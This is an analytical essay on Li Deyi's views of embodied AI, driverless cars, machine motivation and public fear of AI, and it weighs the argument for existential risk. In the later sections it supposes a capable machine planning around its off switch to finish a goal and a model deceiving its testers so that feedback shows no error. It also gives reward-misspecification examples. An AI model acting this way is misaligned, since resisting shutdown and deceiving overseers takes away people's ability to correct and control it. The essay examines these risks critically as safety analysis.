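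Li and colleagues describe the teaching much more clearly than the nucleus. Their most specific statement about what the nucleus contains is that it includes the instructions a processor executes, which every computer has. A baby, by contrast, starts with, or very quickly acquires, expectations about the world, such as that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa.

The evidence for this richer starting core is better. *Can a computer think like a baby?* (Hespos and Shivaram, 2022) discusses a deep-learning system closely modelled on infant cognition, which did better at common-sense physics than one that learned from scratch. This supports Li's idea of a head start, but the head start was in the network's design and didn't need special hardware.

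### The embodied Turing test

A car passes Li's embodied Turing test if people can't tell whether the driving brain or an expert driver is in control. This is an awkward goal because Li and colleagues also want machine driving to be safer, more economical and more comfortable than human driving, and they praise the driving brain for never losing concentration. The test could therefore fail a car for driving too well and pass one that drove like an impatient commuter. An ordinary ride also reveals very little about how a car handles the rare emergencies that matter most. Li and colleagues seem to have had doubts too, because after calling the test the key to unmanned driving, they add that it is "not the focus of artificial intelligence".

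Ku (2025) reports in *迈向人机共生的人工智能* ("Towards Human–Machine Symbiosis") that a Level 4 car failed a related test based on passengers' experience. Level 4 cars need no human driver under the conditions they were designed for. In his May 2026 commentary, Li predicts that the Turing test of the intelligent era will no longer be subjective, but a test that depends on whether people can spot the machine is still subjective. Crash rates would be a more objective measure.

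In their spring 2024 paper, Li and colleagues repeated a joke about the driverless-car industry: "We can hear footsteps on the stairs, but no one comes down." But a year later, Waymo, Google's self-driving company, was operating in several US cities, according to HKU Bulletin's *Computers Take the Wheel* (2025). Caixin's *China's Auto Industry Bets Self-Driving Cars Will Lead to Embodied AI* (2026) reports that self-driving cars may become the first large-scale use of embodied AI, much as Li and colleagues had suggested. Li's worry about interaction still applies. *Embodied Interactive Intelligence Towards Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which Li co-wrote, says that driverless cars still have difficulty aligning with people's intentions and that people often don't understand what the cars are doing.

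### A motive to learn

In the "Ten Questions", Li asks whether a robot without feelings would have any drive to learn, and whether it would have any learning goals if it never sought an education of its own accord. He thinks people get that drive and those goals from desire. He and his colleagues call the search for truth, knowledge and beauty a natural desire that evolution developed. His diagram of the driving brain has a box marked "Motive", but the 2015 article traces the motive to route planning and interaction with people, so a passenger who enters an address gives the car a reason to drive but not to learn.

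A training objective could supply the missing reason. When a network learns to drive from an expert, the training program calculates how far the network's steering differs from the expert's and changes each connection slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions the network steers much better, without ever having to want to. Li comes close to this answer when he writes that any reward or punishment amounts to negative feedback, the principle by which a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Neither reward nor a thermostat's feedback requires desire, but they differ slightly. A thermostat's error shows which way to correct, while a low reward only shows that something went wrong, so the learner has to try alternatives.

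Li's third stage of teaching is harder because the car has to find its own lessons without the expert. Programmers can write an objective for that too. Some have rewarded programs for reaching situations the programs can't yet predict, as a substitute for curiosity. This can work well, but where a child would get bored with a screen of random noise and leave, such a program may get stuck in front of it because it will never learn to predict the noise.

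If a desire is whatever keeps a learner going, such a program has one. In that case, Li can exclude desire from intelligence only if he means a desire that is felt. Either way, people have to choose the program's objective. Li quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. For example, a car rewarded for avoiding sudden braking could learn to leave more room, but it could also learn not to brake for a dog.

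## Fear of AI and the human role beside machines

Much of the fear of AI is that a machine will develop a fault nobody can correct, whereas engineers can find and correct the fault in a car that has learned not to brake for dogs. Li has commented briefly on people's fear of machines several times since 2016. At first he wanted people to take AI more seriously, but by 2026 he wanted them to examine themselves more closely.

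### From awe to self-doubt

In 2016 Zhejiang Online asked Li why people should feel 敬畏 towards AI. The word is usually translated as "awe", and its two characters mean "respect" and "fear". Li was thinking of people who assumed AI was decades away and safe to ignore. He replied that people ought to feel a little awe because machines can copy skills, and because technology evolves much faster than living things and can escape the limits of biology. He wasn't talking about machines doing harm. Ethics came up only in an account of how ethical doubts and technical bottlenecks had at times sent the field into decline.

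In *Interactive Embodied Intelligence of Machines*, Li writes that Turing's 1950 replies to nine objections to thinking machines "essentially critique the current fear of machines". But only one of the nine objections is really about fear. Turing called it the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful, so we should hope that they can't. He thought this too weak to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks dread proves machines can't think, but most people who fear AI today believe that machines can think or soon will. Turing gave them no reason to expect a happy outcome, and in a 1951 talk he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

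Li's best-known remark on the subject, from his January 2026 essay, is that people's anxiety about the future of AI reflects unease about themselves. He could mean unease about rank, since earlier in the essay he describes people who have been alternately angry and anxious since the Dartmouth workshop and who miss the days when only humans had intelligence. But the remark comes straight after he asks how people can live with more wisdom and self-discipline, and whether they are ready, which sounds more like doubt about whether people are fit to manage what they are building. *AI isn't the threat—human ambition is*, an opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East, similarly treats dread of AI as a distraction from humanity's own dark nature. Neither piece seems to acknowledge that doubts about human self-discipline are a good reason to worry about a powerful technology.

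Wounded pride probably explains some of the anxiety, but the origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. A man who fears flying because his father died in a crash may still be on an unsafe plane. Pride is also a poor explanation for the fears of some of the people who worry most. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, helped invent modern neural networks and has good reason to be pleased with them. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival.

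Li doesn't discuss loss of control, extinction caused by machines or Stephen Hawking's warnings in the 2016 interview, the 2024 paper or the 2026 essay. The closest he comes is a sentence in the essay saying that other living things and the universe could exist without humans. He then discusses the limits of human perception, so the sentence is a call for modesty, not a forecast. He explains the fear but neither answers nor rejects the argument behind it.

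### The argument for existential risk

ZDNet's *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI* reports the warning Hawking gave a Beijing conference by video in 2017. He saw no real difference between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, and he thought that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete and might be superseded. Li also thinks that human and machine intelligence are the same in kind and that technology outpaces biology, but he draws a much more cheerful conclusion.

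Getting from those beliefs to a catastrophe takes some further steps:

1. Machines will surpass people in intelligence.
2. These machines will pursue goals.
3. Their goals may not be the ones people meant to give them.
4. People may be unable to correct or stop them.

If all four are true, humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future, which is what "existential risk" means here. Almost any large task goes better with more money, more computing power and fewer interruptions, so a very capable machine could end up in conflict with people over all three, even if its goal is only slightly wrong and not hostile.

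Li accepts the first premise, at least in some sense. The argument works only if machines are better than humans at planning, persuasion and engineering as well as at Go. Li has never settled on a standard for the comparison, but his 2026 prediction that it will become normal for machines to lead seems broad enough for the argument.

The second premise partly describes what companies are building. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, write that developers are turning to general systems that can act on their own and pursue goals, and they list an irreversible loss of human control among the risks. Their co-authors include Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, who all hold posts at Tsinghua University, where Li is also affiliated.

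### Can a machine have a goal without wanting anything?

Since Li separates intelligence from desire, he might reject the second premise by arguing that a machine without desires has no goals. This argument works only if goals require feelings. In the sense that matters for safety, a machine pursues a goal if it changes its actions to reach the same result when circumstances change. A driverless car has no desire to arrive, but it does this whenever it finds a road closed and takes another.

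A more capable machine could treat its own off switch as an obstacle to plan around, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose it has to complete a ten-year building project and knows that someone might switch it off in year three. If it ranks plans only by their chance of finishing the building, plans that keep it running will rank highest. A car's navigation program plans around closed roads but not around being switched off, because its map doesn't include its own power supply. The danger therefore depends on what a machine can represent and do, and building it without desires changes neither.

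Leaving out desire removes some popular fears, such as machines seeking revenge or enjoying power. As Fast Company Middle East notes, Hawking worried instead about a machine that was extremely good at achieving goals that differed from ours.

While discussing corruption in the 2016 interview, Li said that too much desire is frightening, and that even a scientist's desire for knowledge can become an obsession. The obsessive scientist is dangerous because one aim has crowded out all the others. A machine can have the same problem without any desire, because nobody gave it the other aims.

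### Wiener's warning and Li's answer

The third premise is close to Norbert Wiener's warning about the purpose people put into a machine. The warning also covers the fourth premise, because Wiener limited it, in a passage Li quotes, to a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", since it acts too fast and too irrevocably. Li credits the passage to Wiener's *Cybernetics* of 1948, but it comes from an article Wiener published in *Science* in 1960. The condition fits Li's own account of machine thought well, because at his figure of a picosecond per thought, a machine has a trillion thoughts in the second a person takes to reach for the switch.

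Li's answer begins with negative feedback, which he also takes from Wiener. An engineer sets a target *r*, sensors measure the actual state *y*, and the controller acts to shrink the deviation

*e* = *r* − *y*.

If a tractor is 20 centimetres left of its target, the middle of the row, the controller steers right until the error *e* is zero. Li thinks reward and punishment work the same way.

Feedback makes *e* small whatever *r* is, so it can't show that *r* was the right target. Suppose a farmer tells a spraying machine to work until its camera sees no weeds. The deviation reaches zero if the machine kills the weeds, kills everything green, or gets mud on the lens. Wiener's warning was about choosing the target. Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, compares powerful AI to a genie, for whom even an innocent wish like "make my home eco-friendly"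 may have unintended consequences. For example, the genie could grant that wish by turning off the heating in January.

Li's answer deals with the target through human teaching. He uses "mission alignment" to mean human teaching combined with the machine's own learning and its understanding of the tasks people define. He wants "guide engineers" to do the teaching, by analogy with the well-paid prompt engineers who worked on ChatGPT. For a farming machine, they would be people who know how to farm. In his 2024 paper he also criticised Yann LeCun's proposed design for lacking human control and interaction, so he doesn't take control for granted.

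This idea has a lot of merit. People can't write down everything they want, but they can usually recognise when something is going wrong. A farmer who never thought to mention the hedge will grab the controls when the sprayer heads for it, and the machine can learn from that. Li's three stages of teaching also keep a machine under supervision until it does well. In one of his examples, a tractor moves at the same speed however fast it computes, so there is time to stop it. Wolchover describes a similar hope among AI researchers that machines could learn what people truly desire instead of just obeying commands.

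The method works less well when the teacher can't judge the work. An expert driver can see that a car is too close to a lorry. But if a machine designs a drug that no chemist understands, chemists can't correct it by demonstration, and Li's own forecast leads to such cases. Software also acts much faster than tractors, and an agent that moves money or rewrites code may finish before anyone checks. If a machine behaves well with an expert in the cab, that is evidence that it will behave well alone, but it may have learned only what the expert tolerates.

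Suppose a company gives a model plenty of human teaching and finds, in tests before release, that it still deceives people. Deception would be an especially difficult fault for Li's approach because, as with the sprayer that has mud on its lens, the feedback shows no error when a machine misleads its teachers. If the company can then withhold the model, the fourth premise is false of that model. The premise may be true of a model that also deceives the testers.

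In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi said that reinforcement learning from human feedback would very probably fail for superintelligence. In this current method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng would rather have a machine that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own. This is almost the opposite of Li's approach, which takes emotion out of the machine. Zeng doesn't have a tested method either, and a machine with feelings of its own might be harder to control.

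### Lead dancers

In 2016, Li was very confident about how people would work beside machines. He expected people to create, manage or use robots, make up for the robots' weaknesses, and replace old robots with new ones. He thought "robot-kind" might one day live in harmony with humans. He said people and robots would dance together, with people still leading.

Li's example was a farmer who runs a hundred driverless tractors from home and only has to check which one has a problem. This is more comfortable than ploughing with an ox, but 99 tractor drivers would need other work, and being a user of robots isn't a job. In 2026 Li wrote that human imagination and creativity will flourish once machines have met people's material needs. He didn't say how people without work would get their share of what the machines produce.

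By then Li had dropped the image of the lead dancer. In her summary of his 2023 paper, Liu describes a spiral of mutual learning in which people give machines their missions, and counts Li "among the optimists". In 2024 he wrote that people would teach machines and learn from them, and that eventually nobody would care whether a person or a machine had created an innovation. In the 2026 essay, people and machines create together under a motto Li adapted from the sociologist Fei Xiaotong, which means roughly that each has its own intelligence, each values the other's, and both share them. Fei was writing about cultures living side by side, with none leading the others.

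If people keep leading, it could be because they still contribute something machines can't. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of people and programs could beat programs playing alone, but the people added less and less as the programs improved. Li can't argue that creativity is what only people contribute, because he writes in the same 2026 essay that machines can create.

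Other Chinese technologists have suggested different human contributions. According to 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), the computer scientist He Jifeng names defining problems, checking results and moral judgment. He also says that the depth and quality of everything AI produces depend on the depth of human understanding, which is hard to reconcile with AI proofs of conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Checking results is a more plausible role for humans, at least where it is easier than doing the work. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, points to relationships and trust. People may long prefer to buy a house from another person, even if a machine knows more about houses. That would preserve some jobs, but it wouldn't give the people doing them control over the machines.

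People could also lead because they have authority. A passenger who can't drive still tells the taxi driver where to go, and ministers direct scientists who know far more than they do. This is the best defence of casting people as the lead dancer. People needn't be cleverer than machines for it to work, but machines must stop when people tell them to. Li assumes they will when he talks about replacing old robots with new ones, but the fourth premise casts doubt on this.

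In July 2026 Li Deyi's elder brother, the remote-sensing scientist Li Deren, then 87, told students at Wuhan University that "we" do not fear AI but must be smarter than it and use it well as a tool. He warned that people who get lazy around AI will grow duller while the clever grow cleverer. This is sensible advice for students, but it is alarming as a condition for safety, because people will fail to stay smarter than AI if Li Deyi's forecast is right.

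Some warnings in China are now much blunter. Zeng told People's Daily that an AI arms race would do immeasurable harm, and that rushing for quick results could put humanity in a danger from which it would never recover. Wu Hequan, a member of the same academy as Li, discussed how to reduce the risks of AI agents in an interview that China Daily published in English as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Li asks in his essay whether people are ready for the coming change, but he doesn't say what they should do if they aren't. Zeng favors slowing down a little to make the foundations safe first.
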